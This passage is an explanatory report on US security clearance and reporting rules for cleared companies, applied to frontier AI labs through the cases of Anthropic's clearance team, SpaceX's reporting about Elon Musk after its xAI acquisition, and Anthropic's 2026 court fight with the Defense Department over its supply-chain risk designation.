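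By August 2026 the emphasis had moved from testing to contracts. Anthropic's job listing for a *Personnel Security Management Specialist* covers managing clearances for employees on defense and intelligence contracts, briefing and training cleared staff, and handling their reports of foreign travel and contacts. It describes these duties as critical to Anthropic's ability to support classified government work and says the successful candidate would be "the second hire on the industrial security team since the program's inception". Anthropic was recruiting for the position while still in court over the Defense Department's attempt to exclude the company.

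### A very small team

The first hire was likely the security officer, in which case the team would have two people once Anthropic filled the job. A job-board copy of Anthropic's *Solutions Architect* listing gives the whole company's size as 5,001 to 10,000 employees, a rough figure but the right order of magnitude.

The comparison exaggerates the workload, which depends more on how many employees have clearances than on how many work at the company. Anthropic hasn't published the number of cleared employees. The workload also depends on whether the company stores classified material. The August 2026 listing makes the team responsible for facility clearances, personnel security, contracts, policies and compliance, but mentions safeguarding only as an "adjacent" field in which experience would help. This might mean that most of Anthropic's classified work takes place at government or partner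 sites, where the host's procedures apply, but the listing is weak evidence for that.

Other staff share the work. Anthropic's *Security GRC Specialist, Public Sector* belongs to a separate compliance team that seeks government authorization for computer systems, including systems for Secret and intelligence information. The phrase "second hire" may also exclude employees who transferred from other teams. The phrase is hard to reconcile with the early 2025 plan for a head of public sector security who would build a team. Anthropic may have left that job unfilled, combined it with the security officer's, or counted it as part of another team.

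Even so, a small team is a risk because the security officer's post can't be left vacant. If Anthropic's only specialist resigned, the company would need a replacement who already held an active Top Secret clearance, which the job listing requires. The new specialist is to serve as backup on facility clearance matters. The listing also calls for automating work with Claude and other AI tools "wherever possible", but warns that government constraints will keep much of it manual. Automation may save time on forms and reminders, but it can't provide a second person to fill the post.

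### How independent is the security officer?

Section 117.7 gives the security officer duties but little independence. It doesn't set a fixed term, let the officer report directly to the board as of right, or require DCSA's approval for a dismissal. The officer can have other duties, including commercial ones. Some foreign-owned companies must have outside directors, but the rule doesn't require them for cleared companies in general.

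Anthropic's job listings show that the company wanted security managers who would also serve its commercial aims. The head of public sector security was to advocate for "Anthropic's interests" with agencies and balance security requirements with business objectives. Most companies would want the same, and a security officer who ignored the business would soon lose the cooperation of colleagues. Combining these roles also gives the people enforcing the rules a stake in keeping contracts on schedule. The listings don't show whom the security officer reports to.

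The officer's influence comes mainly from the government. DCSA can inspect without notice, and the company must let federal representatives interview employees, including the officer, in private. The company must tell DCSA when it replaces the officer, which at least gives the agency a chance to ask why. The company must also tell all staff about government hotlines for reporting security problems. An executive who overrules the officer risks the company's clearance and must still certify at the end of the year that management supports the program.

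These protections work best when the senior management official and the security officer want the same thing. They are much weaker when the problem is the senior management official's own conduct, because the security officer must then report the person who appointed them and can replace them.

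## What a cleared company must report: SpaceX, xAI and Elon Musk

In December 2024, The New York Times reported in *Elon Musk and SpaceX face federal reviews* that SpaceX's security staff had complained to federal agencies that the company was leaving out information it should have reported about its chief executive, Elon Musk. SpaceX had done classified launch and satellite work for years. In February 2026 it acquired xAI, the frontier lab that develops the Grok models.

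A cleared company must report certain events to the government under 32 CFR § 117.8. Its cleared employees must also report certain events in their own lives, and sometimes in each other's, under SEAD 3.

### What the company reports

Section 117.8 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Reporting requirements*, groups reports by recipient. For a company overseen by the Defense Department, most reports go to DCSA. The section sets no deadline in hours or days, but agencies can add their own.

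| Event | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversive activity at a company location | Nearest FBI field office, with a copy to DCSA | Promptly and in writing, though a phone call can come first |
| Adverse information about a cleared employee | DCSA | None stated |
| Suspicious contact with a cleared employee, or an attempt to get unauthorized access | DCSA | None stated |
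| New owners, new key managers or a material change in foreign ownership | DCSA | None stated, but talks that could lead to foreign control are themselves reportable |
| Emergency that leaves a site unable to protect classified material | DCSA | As soon as possible |
| Loss, compromise or suspected compromise of classified information | DCSA | Inquiry immediately, initial report promptly if the inquiry confirms it, final report after the investigation |
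| Cyber incident on an approved classified system | DCSA | Immediately |
| Cyber incident on an unclassified company system | Set by the contract | Set by the contract |

The Code of Federal Regulations defines adverse information broadly, to include anything that reflects badly on a cleared employee's integrity or character, or suggests that the employee may be less able to protect classified information. The company must not report rumor or innuendo, but it must report what it knows even if the employee has since left. An employee may be unable to sue the company for defamation over a required report, under a line of court cases that began with *Becker v. Philco* in 1967.

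A cleared company may have to report a change in ownership early in a deal. A lab that opened talks with a foreign fund would have to tell DCSA in writing if the talks might reasonably lead to effective foreign control. It would have to update its SF 328, the foreign ownership questionnaire, if a smaller foreign investment materially changed its earlier answers.

If classified information gets out, the final report must name the people primarily responsible and list any earlier incidents they caused. It must also describe any disciplinary action and indicate whether the cause was deliberate disregard, negligence or a pattern of carelessness.

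The cyber rules require companies with classified Defense Department contracts to send DCSA a description of the attack, a sample of any malware they have isolated, and a summary of the defense information at risk. The Department can also ask to examine a company's equipment, but only to find out whether someone took information it held for a defense program.

The most valuable things on an AI developer's network are its model weights, the numerical values needed to run a copy of the model, and these are usually unclassified. If someone stole them, the cyber paragraph would require only the reports that the lab's contracts require. But the duty to report possible espionage can extend to activity on unclassified systems, so a cleared lab that suspected a foreign intelligence service of the theft would probably have to tell the FBI and DCSA, even if it had lost nothing classified. Part 117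 puts no such duty on a lab without a clearance.

### What cleared employees report

SEAD 3, *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information* (2017), is a directive from the Director of National Intelligence, who sets clearance policy for the whole government as Security Executive Agent. DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2021) explains how contractors should apply the directive and extends it to employees whose clearances are still being processed. Employees report to their company's security officer, who enters the information in a Defense Department database. DCSA began checking companies' compliance in March 2022.

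Everyone with a clearance must report private foreign travel, any unofficial contact with a foreign intelligence service, and close, continuing relationships with foreign nationals. They must also report attempts to obtain classified information from them, arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, treatment for alcohol or drug problems, and any application for foreign citizenship or a foreign passport. DCSA's letter adds some items, including cryptocurrency that an employee knowingly keeps in a wallet on a foreign exchange.

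DCSA's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid*, a two-page checklist, has nine more items that apply to people with Top Secret access but not to those with Secret:

- foreign business involvement, bank accounts and property
- voting in a foreign election
- unusual financial gains
- marriage, a new cohabitant, a foreign roommate, or the adoption of a child who isn't a US citizen

The reporting threshold for an unusual gain is $10,000, and SEAD 3 gives inheritances and winnings as examples. An employee of a frontier lab might gain far more by selling company shares. Neither SEAD 3 nor DCSA's letter mentions such sales, so a careful employee would ask the security officer whether to report them.

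Cleared employees must also report certain things about cleared colleagues, including crime, drug misuse, unexplained wealth, heavy debt, and mental health problems that might affect their ability to protect information. They must also report "an unwillingness to comply with rules and regulations", which could cover a great deal at a company where staff argue openly with management. An employee who fails to report can lose their clearance.

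### A cleared researcher's year

A researcher at a frontier lab overseen by DCSA might hold a Top Secret clearance but do mostly unclassified work on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend.

In the spring the researcher flies to Vienna to present a paper. The lab pays, but the trip counts as unofficial because DCSA treats foreign travel as official only if it directly supports a US government contract. Before leaving, the researcher gives the security officer an itinerary, passport details, an emergency contact, the names of any foreign traveling companions, and a list of planned contacts with foreign citizens, companies or governments. SEAD 3 requires approval in advance, but the Defense Department treats the trip as approved once the researcher has filed the itinerary and the security officer has reported it and passed on a travel safety guide. A trip to China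 would also need a counterintelligence briefing.

If the researcher decides while in Vienna to spend a weekend in Prague, they must tell the security officer within five business days of returning home. They don't need to report small talk with foreign attendees.

At the conference the researcher agrees to write a paper with a Chinese citizen who works in Beijing. The rules are least clear on this point. DCSA exempts contacts that occur solely as part of an employee's "official duties", but doesn't specify in its letter whether unclassified research for a private employer qualifies. If such research qualifies, the researcher has nothing to report unless the two become close or one becomes personally obligated to the other.

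If the exemption doesn't apply, the researcher must also report a continuing contact that involves personal information. DCSA's test is whether the researcher knows the coauthor's name and nationality, expects further contact, and has shared something personal that the public couldn't normally find out. Exchanging drafts and results wouldn't meet this test, but talking about a family illness might. The researcher must report the relationship before it begins or as soon as possible afterward, and update the report only if the relationship changes significantly. Telling the security officer at the start is the cautious choice. Because the rule depends on citizenship rather than location, the same questions arise about a coauthor who is a Chinese citizen working in the same San Francisco office.

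In the summer the researcher's partner moves in. The researcher has to report the partner's name, citizenship, and date and place of birth, beforehand if possible, even if the partner is American. With only a Secret clearance, the researcher wouldn't have to report an American partner, but would still have to report a close relationship with a foreign one. An ordinary roommate has to be reported only if the researcher has a Top Secret clearance and the roommate is a foreign national who stays more than 30 days.

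In the fall, a recruiter for a foreign AI company contacts the researcher. SEAD 3 doesn't list job offers, so a plain offer may need no report. If the recruiter asks about the researcher's classified work, or offers money for a "consulting call" about it, the researcher should tell the security officer at once. The officer reports the approach to DCSA as a suspicious contact, including the recruiter's name, how the recruiter made contact and what information they wanted. If the approach looks like possible espionage, the company must also write to the FBI. If the recruiter seems to work for an intelligence service, the officer should also contact DCSA's counterintelligence agent directly.

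### What the press reported about Musk

Musk held a Secret clearance at SpaceX until about 2018, when the company applied to upgrade him to Top Secret, according to the Times. DCSA took more than two years to approve the application, more than double the average time. The delay overlapped with concerns about his business interests in China and his marijuana use on a podcast.

The Times drew on internal documents and on people with knowledge of the company, most of them unnamed. These people said that since at least 2021 Musk and his team had failed to report some of his meetings with foreign leaders and some details of his travel, such as full itineraries. They also said he hadn't reported his use of ketamine, for which he says he has a prescription. When employees asked whether to report things that Musk had posted on X or that the press had covered, senior managers sometimes told them not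 to.

According to the Times, at least three federal bodies were reviewing the matter. The Defense Department's inspector general opened a review in 2024, and the Air Force and the Pentagon's intelligence and security office began theirs that November, after questions from Senator Jeanne Shaheen and another lawmaker. No agency had accused Musk of disclosing classified information.

The published rules cover some of these allegations more clearly than others. A trip to sell satellite internet service to a foreign government would count as unofficial travel under DCSA's definition, so Musk would have had to list planned meetings with its leaders. The Times's sources also complained that SpaceX left out what people had discussed in the meetings, but SEAD 3 doesn't generally require that. Neither SEAD 3 nor DCSA's letter lists the lawful use of a prescribed drug as reportable, although SpaceX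 might have had to report it as adverse information.

Companies under the Defense Department didn't have to start reporting foreign travel under Part 117 until August 2022, so omissions in 2021 may not have broken that rule. But Musk may have had stricter duties under particular contracts or programs, whose terms aren't public.

The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that SpaceX had chosen not to seek higher access for Musk. SpaceX's lawyers had advised against it, according to Fox Business' *Why Elon Musk doesn't have access*, a summary of the Journal's story. They expected an application to raise questions about his contacts with foreign officials and his past drug use, and the answers could have put his existing clearance at risk. Futurism reported that about 400 SpaceX employees had access that Musk lacked. The Daily Beast noted that without it, he couldn't enter the classified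 facilities of Starshield, SpaceX's government satellite business, or learn details of some of the spy satellites his rockets carried.

A company doesn't have to apply for more access. But if Musk had already reported what SEAD 3 required, an application should have revealed little new about his recent foreign contacts. If the Journal described the lawyers' advice correctly, it suggests they thought the government didn't know everything.

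The Times reported instead that the Air Force had denied Musk entry to its special access programs around August 2023. A Pentagon official attributed the decision partly to his foreign contacts and investments. Both accounts could be true if they concern different programs. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said such a denial "doesn't really imply anything about that person", because these programs admit only people with a need to know.

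### Replies, court records and the missing outcome

Musk, SpaceX and their lawyer didn't respond to the Times before it published. Musk then posted "Deep state traitors are coming after me" on X, without addressing the specific omissions. His lawyer told the Journal that its reporting contained "false facts" but didn't identify them. The inspector general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Kendall told Shaheen that privacy law prevented him from discussing the case.

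Two days after the Times article appeared, Jacob Silverman filed a public records request, *Elon Musk Security Clearance Review* (2024), for the final report of the Pentagon intelligence office's review. In early 2025 the request still had no estimated completion date. On May 1, House Oversight Democrats (2025) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for the files on foreign influence and foreign preference from Musk's clearance investigation.

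The Times had more success in court, though with a narrower request. In September 2024 it had asked DCSA for a list of Musk's clearances and their scope. DCSA found a two-page document but refused to release it on privacy grounds. The Times sued, and in October 2025 Judge Denise Cote ruled in its favor in *New York Times Company v. United States Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency* (published on FindLaw). Musk had weakened his privacy claim by writing on X that he had held a Top Secret clearance "for many years" and had others "that themselves are classified". Cote also found that the public could learn from the list how DCSA had responded to his statements about drugs and foreign leaders.

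In March 2026, Cote narrowed what the government had to release, according to the Department of Justice's *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Defense Counterintelligence & Security Agency* (2026). He let it redact two entries on national security grounds and withhold the first page, which had come from a separate system and didn't contain the list. The Times was then entitled to one partly redacted page. A list of clearances could show what access Musk had, but not whether he or SpaceX had reported his travel and meetings.

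No findings from the three reviews appear to be public, so it isn't known whether investigators confirmed the lapses, found them minor or dropped the matter.

### Enforcing the rules against a founder

The case severely tests a system that relies on a company to report on its own boss. The Air Force paid for the staff who handled these reports, but they worked for SpaceX. The Times's sources said the staff let Musk ignore many of the procedures because they feared for their jobs, and that SpaceX had fired or forced out some employees who complained. In November 2024 one of those employees emailed senior executives and accused them of choosing which government rules to follow. The personnel department called him the same day and pressed him to leave, according to three people, and he agreed to resign.

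SpaceX's board may be no more able to discipline Musk than his subordinates are, because he controls board elections. The company's prospectus, as quoted by PolicyRisk, put his share of the votes at about 82.4 percent after its stock market listing. Outside pressure on him would therefore have to come mostly from the government. If the government took away his clearance, SpaceX might be able to keep its own by formally excluding him from classified information.

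The government has its own reasons to hesitate before suspending SpaceX's classified work. SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the military's main launch program in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). A suspension would have delayed the government's satellites. Politics may also have played a part. Musk was about to join the Trump administration when the Times published its story, and two defense officials said senior Pentagon leaders had told staff not to discuss the matter, to avoid becoming his targets. The president can also grant a clearance to anyone, whatever the agencies advise.

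The controls the government operated itself seem to have worked best. DCSA could spend two years on the Top Secret application, and the Air Force could refuse special access without waiting for SpaceX to report anything. SpaceX was still responsible for enforcing restrictions inside its own facilities. Its executives assured the Pentagon that they kept Musk out of the most sensitive discussions, but one official said the Pentagon still worried that he had joined some of them.

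### When a cleared company absorbs a lab

Section 117.8 requires a report when control of a cleared company changes. SpaceX may have had no such change to report when it took over xAI, because Musk already controlled both companies. But the takeover changed SpaceX's list of shareholders, since investors in xAI received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each of their own, according to The American Bazaar. Any foreign investors in xAI therefore became investors in SpaceX. If that materially changed SpaceX's earlier answers about foreign interests, it had to file an updated SF 328.

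Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim were already worried about SpaceX's foreign shareholders when news of the merger broke. Three days later, they sent Hegseth a letter citing press reports and court testimony that Chinese investors had bought SpaceX shares, some through offshore vehicles (Warren and Kim, 2026). They asked whether DCSA had reviewed the company for foreign ownership, control or influence, and whether it had required any remedy. They wrote that the xAI deal made their questions "even more salient", but acknowledged that nobody had published the size of the Chinese stake or shown that it carried any influence over the company. They asked for answers by February 20, and no reply appears to be public.

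SpaceX's day-to-day reporting duties depend on xAI's legal position in the group. If xAI is a separate subsidiary, SpaceX's clearance doesn't extend to it, and possible espionage at xAI's offices wouldn't clearly fall under SpaceX's duty to report. If SpaceX has merged xAI into the cleared company, the duty covers those offices too. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus it filed in June 2026, confirms that some of its government contracts require facility clearances, but the passage doesn't identify which legal entities hold them.

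In either case, xAI's researchers take on SEAD 3 duties when they individually enter the clearance process, not when their employer changes owners. A researcher who joined a classified SpaceX project would have to begin reporting foreign trips and relationships, while a colleague on the same model team might not have to. SpaceX's established security staff could help researchers through the process, an advantage over a lab that has to build its own security team.

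Staff turnover would add to SpaceX's reporting work, because the company has to report the departure of every cleared employee and any change among its key managers. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a wave of departures from xAI and a March 2026 post in which Musk said the lab was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

The lab's product also creates a new way to lose control of classified information. SpaceX warned investors that its use of AI could lead to the disclosure of sensitive information, "including classified" material. If a cleared engineer pasted Secret text into an unclassified version of Grok, SpaceX would have to start an inquiry immediately and, if it confirmed a compromise, report it to DCSA. It would probably also have to trace copies of the text through chat logs and any data set aside for training. According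 to its prospectus, SpaceX could lose existing contracts if it failed to keep its clearances. If the lab and the rocket business share a legal entity, a serious security failure at the lab could therefore put launch contracts at risk.

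## Inspection, suspension and loss of a clearance: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can lose its facility clearance through poor security or because the government no longer needs the company to access classified information. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department raises the second possibility. In early 2026 the Department declared Anthropic a national security risk and began moving its classified work to other AI developers. It did not cite any mishandling of classified information.

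### What happens in a security review

DCSA inspects cleared companies through recurring security reviews, some in person and some remote. Field office chiefs decide which facilities to review first. An industrial security representative examines the company's security program, and an information systems specialist examines any classified computers. A company that refuses to take part can't keep its clearance.

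According to DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process*, reviewers compare the company's procedures with Part 117 to find gaps. They discuss how an adversary might try to reach the classified information at that facility and whether the company's defenses would stop the attempt. They also check that the company has fixed the problems DCSA found in its previous review.

DCSA defines a vulnerability as a failure to comply with Part 117 that someone could exploit, such as poor records of who has access to what. It defines a violation as an incident that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. Most violations come to light because the company reports them, and most are data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system.

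At the end of the review, DCSA rates the facility superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. It first checks compliance. A facility with no critical or systemic vulnerabilities and no serious security issues is in "general conformity" and gets at least a satisfactory rating. DCSA scores the whole company in four categories: compliance with the rule, management support, security awareness and "security community".

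The rating affects how long the company has to fix what the reviewers found. Serious vulnerabilities can also lead DCSA to suspend or revoke the clearance, but this must be rare, because DCSA puts 99 percent of facilities in general conformity. That figure offers limited reassurance, because a facility in general conformity can have several lesser vulnerabilities, and many facilities wait years between reviews.

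### How often DCSA inspects

Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. According to GAO, DCSA completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal year 2025, slightly fewer than the 4,692 the year before but well above the 2,775 in 2022, when the pandemic was still limiting visits. With more than 12,500 cleared facilities, that is one review per facility about every two years and eight months.

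DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities for every year a review is late. DCSA documented 815 violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025 and had closed 576 of them by September 2025.

DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security in 2025, up from 403 a year earlier, but only 329 were in the field. In 2023 it told the Pentagon's intelligence and security office that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of the cleared industrial base as required. DCSA proposed three levels of extra funding, the largest of which would have added more than 400 field staff over several years. By September 2025 the office had adopted none of them. Its officials said DCSA's memo lacked data and didn't tie the request closely enough to policy requirements.

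DCSA has too few reviewers to visit every facility, so it chooses among them using a scoring tool with 17 risk indicators. Its 2024 guidance gives weight to technologies that foreign adversaries target and to foreign ownership. A frontier lab would probably rank high for its technology, and one with large foreign investors might also rank high for foreign ownership.

A lab that keeps no classified material on site could still get less attention. DCSA assigns many such facilities to a central office, which was set up in 2019 and oversees about 5,000 of them. GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 regional employees, and participants in every group criticized the office, citing thin staffing and unhappy contractors. The office was supposed to reduce these employees' own workload, so GAO recommended a full assessment of how well it works, and the Defense Department agreed. DCSA also plans 800 to 1,200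 extra remote reviews in fiscal year 2026.

### Invalidation, revocation and administrative termination

Paragraphs (n) and (o) of § 117.9 in the Code of Federal Regulations give DCSA three ways to suspend or end a clearance:

| Action | Grounds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Invalidation | None stated | The company can't bid on or win new classified work, but can continue existing work if the customer agrees |
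| Revocation | The company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information, or can't comply with Part 117 | The clearance ends and the company must return or dispose of its classified material |
| Administrative termination | The company no longer needs access, or asks for the clearance to end | The same as revocation |

Invalidation works as a suspension. It pressures a company to fix a problem without stopping a project the government depends on. If DCSA invalidated SpaceX's clearance, for example, the Space Force could let SpaceX continue with satellite launches already under contract, but the company could not take on new ones.

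Administrative termination carries no finding of fault. DCSA must first coordinate with the affected customers, so an agency that still needs the company has a chance to object.

### What rights a company has

Section 117.9 doesn't give a company the right to written reasons, a hearing or an appeal when DCSA acts against its clearance. The company's employees have more protection. Under Executive Order 10865, issued in 1960, an employee who faces losing a clearance generally gets a written statement of reasons and can reply, appear in person with a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. In Defense Department cases, an administrative judge holds the hearing, and either side can appeal the decision to a board.

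Even individuals have little chance of getting an outside body to reconsider the merits of a clearance decision. The main precedent is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could review whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the executive branch should judge whether someone is likely to protect secrets.

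*Egan* concerned an individual and an administrative board, so it doesn't directly settle what a court could do for a company. But its reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a company, whose reliability depends on its owners and managers as well as its staff. A company would probably do better to argue that DCSA broke its own rules or violated the Constitution than that DCSA misjudged the risk. In another 1988 case, *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee's constitutional claims to be reviewed in court.

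### The terms Anthropic refused

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Defense Department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for staff. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that existing surveillance law wasn't written for what AI makes possible.

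Both restrictions were already in place when DCSA granted the company's clearance. They were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the Department used Claude and had no technical means to enforce the restrictions.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Chief executive Dario Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

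The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and others. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3 and gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

The Energy Department's nuclear security agency sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The Defense Department canceled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

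Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Department's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also objected that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a restriction.

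### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington that the Department had designated it under two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Defense Secretary exclude suppliers from national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 law on supply chain security, and challenges to its use go straight to the appeals court. On March 9, Anthropic filed one case in the appeals court and another in a different court.

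On March 26, the California court temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation and the two announcements. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for public criticism, denied it any chance to respond beforehand and misused § 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system.

Lin relied heavily on how Claude is deployed. The Department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Once a model is deployed, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or read what users type. By then the government had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere mid-operation. It argued that Anthropic might build a hidden flaw into a future model. But it conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left distrust of the company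 as the only reason to treat Anthropic differently.

Lin also found that the government hadn't behaved as if it feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The appeals court reached the opposite result on September 25, upholding the § 4713 designation by 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that continued use of Claude was a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also held that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over how the law defines a supply chain risk.

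The rulings concern different laws, so they conflict more in their reasoning than in their legal effect. Section 4713 covers sabotage or manipulation by any person, so the government doesn't have to treat the supplier as an adversary. The appeals judges were also wary of intervening from the start. In April, they refused to suspend the designation after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control of military purchasing during a war.

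After September, the Department could exclude Claude from its supply chain, including contractors' work on the Department's systems. Lin's ruling against the wider measures, such as the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, still stood.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

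### Moving the classified work

The Department began moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of that work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, a military data and targeting system that the contractor Palantir runs, had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

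Michael is a party to the dispute, so his account of how happy users are deserves some caution. His 90 percent figure is an estimate, and the end-of-September date was a target. But even Lin's ruling left the Department free to choose another supplier, and Michael gave a reason to do so that would apply even without the dispute, which was that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whichever company made it.

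The government had kept some ties with Anthropic, however. Lin's order cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic was also in frequent contact with several agencies about how to use it.

### Can losing customers end a clearance?

Under § 117.9, a company can lose its clearance even if its security is good. Paragraph (c)(1) requires a company to need access to classified information for a legitimate government purpose, both to get a clearance and to keep it. If that need ends, paragraph (n)(1) allows DCSA to terminate the clearance administratively. An agency could therefore end its classified contracts with a company over a policy disagreement, and DCSA could later terminate the clearance for lack of need without making any finding about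 the company.

The rule allows DCSA to terminate a clearance but doesn't require it to, and § 117.9 sets no deadline for finding new work. The need for a clearance could come from a US agency other than the Defense Department, or from a foreign government. It could also come from a cleared contractor that needed Anthropic for classified work, although the Defense Department has barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on the department's work. One continuing classified project with an intelligence agency or the Energy Department might be enough.

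Anthropic's successful defense in California could complicate its position on a facility clearance. The defense showed that the company only provides the model on the Department's systems, a role that may not require a clearance. Its need for a clearance probably depends more on other work, such as testing models with the government or helping classified users directly.

The Department could also try to end the clearance on security grounds. Paragraph (c)(8) requires that a cleared company not pose an "unacceptable risk to national security interests", in the security agency's judgment. Michael used similar wording in his memo, where he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The Department could argue that a company it has lawfully excluded as a supply chain risk no longer meets that condition, and it could cite an appeals court ruling from September.

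That argument has a weakness, because the designation concerns whether Claude is safe to use in military systems, whereas revocation depends on whether Anthropic can protect secrets and follow Part 117. A company can do both and still sell a product that the Department distrusts. DCSA could more easily justify invalidation, because paragraph (o) contains no stated grounds for it.

None of this is known to have happened. The Department was still maintaining the clearance in March, according to Anthropic's complaint, and none of the three government actions that Lin reviewed targeted the clearance. Anthropic's hiring for its clearance team in August suggests that the company expected to need the clearance, but it might have advertised the job in the hope of winning in court. Whether the clearance is still valid after the September ruling and the move to other suppliers isn't public.

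Even if termination involved no finding of fault, Anthropic would need a new sponsor to return to classified work and would have to be vetted again, which took 18 months the first time. Its cleared employees would lose the access they hold through the company. A lab that wants to avoid this has an extra reason to accept a customer's terms, especially if it has only one or two classified customers.

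Anthropic could challenge a termination in court, where the government's motive might matter. Lin treated the right to be considered for government contracts as constitutionally protected when the government also damages a company's reputation. A court might extend that reasoning if DCSA ended a clearance as part of a public campaign against a company. It would be much less likely to do so if DCSA waited until the classified work had plainly ended and then applied the ordinary rule.

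### NSPM-11 and the "pattern of conduct"

On June 5, 2026, while both cases were pending, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in defense and intelligence, including security partnerships with AI developers. Section 3(b) requires the Defense Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems to end contracts and subcontracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies may end a contract for default, if the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

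Section 2(c) of the memorandum, the policy that matters most for Anthropic, requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic or mention usage restrictions. A technical shutdown switch would clearly conflict with section 2(c). It is less clear whether a contract term that the company can't enforce technically would also conflict, though the government could argue that a legal right to object is a way to prevent use.

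Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, for purposes such as testing, sharing threat intelligence and urgent operations. They must report each waiver to two senior White House officials within 30 days.

Paragraph (n)(1) of NSPM-11 could affect facility clearances, though the memorandum doesn't mention them. If every defense and intelligence agency ended its contracts with a lab, the lab might have no remaining need for access. A waiver for classified testing could preserve that need for up to a year.

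In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements. Labs would then know the terms before they bid, whereas Anthropic faced a demand to change terms the government had already accepted.

### Supplier control or pressure?

The government's defenders argue that a military can't depend on a supplier that decides which lawful operations its product may support. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael's account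 of the December meeting best illustrates this concern, because if officers really had to call a company for permission during an operation, the delay could lead to deaths.

The government's concern about hidden flaws is also reasonable. Testing can't prove that a model will behave well in every situation, and the developer shapes the model's behavior before the military receives it. An official who doubted a developer's intentions would have few ways to settle that doubt. But every frontier lab has the same power over its models, so this is a reason to test every lab's models and use several. It is a reason to exclude Anthropic only if the company's conduct suggests that it would abuse that power, and Lin found no such evidence.

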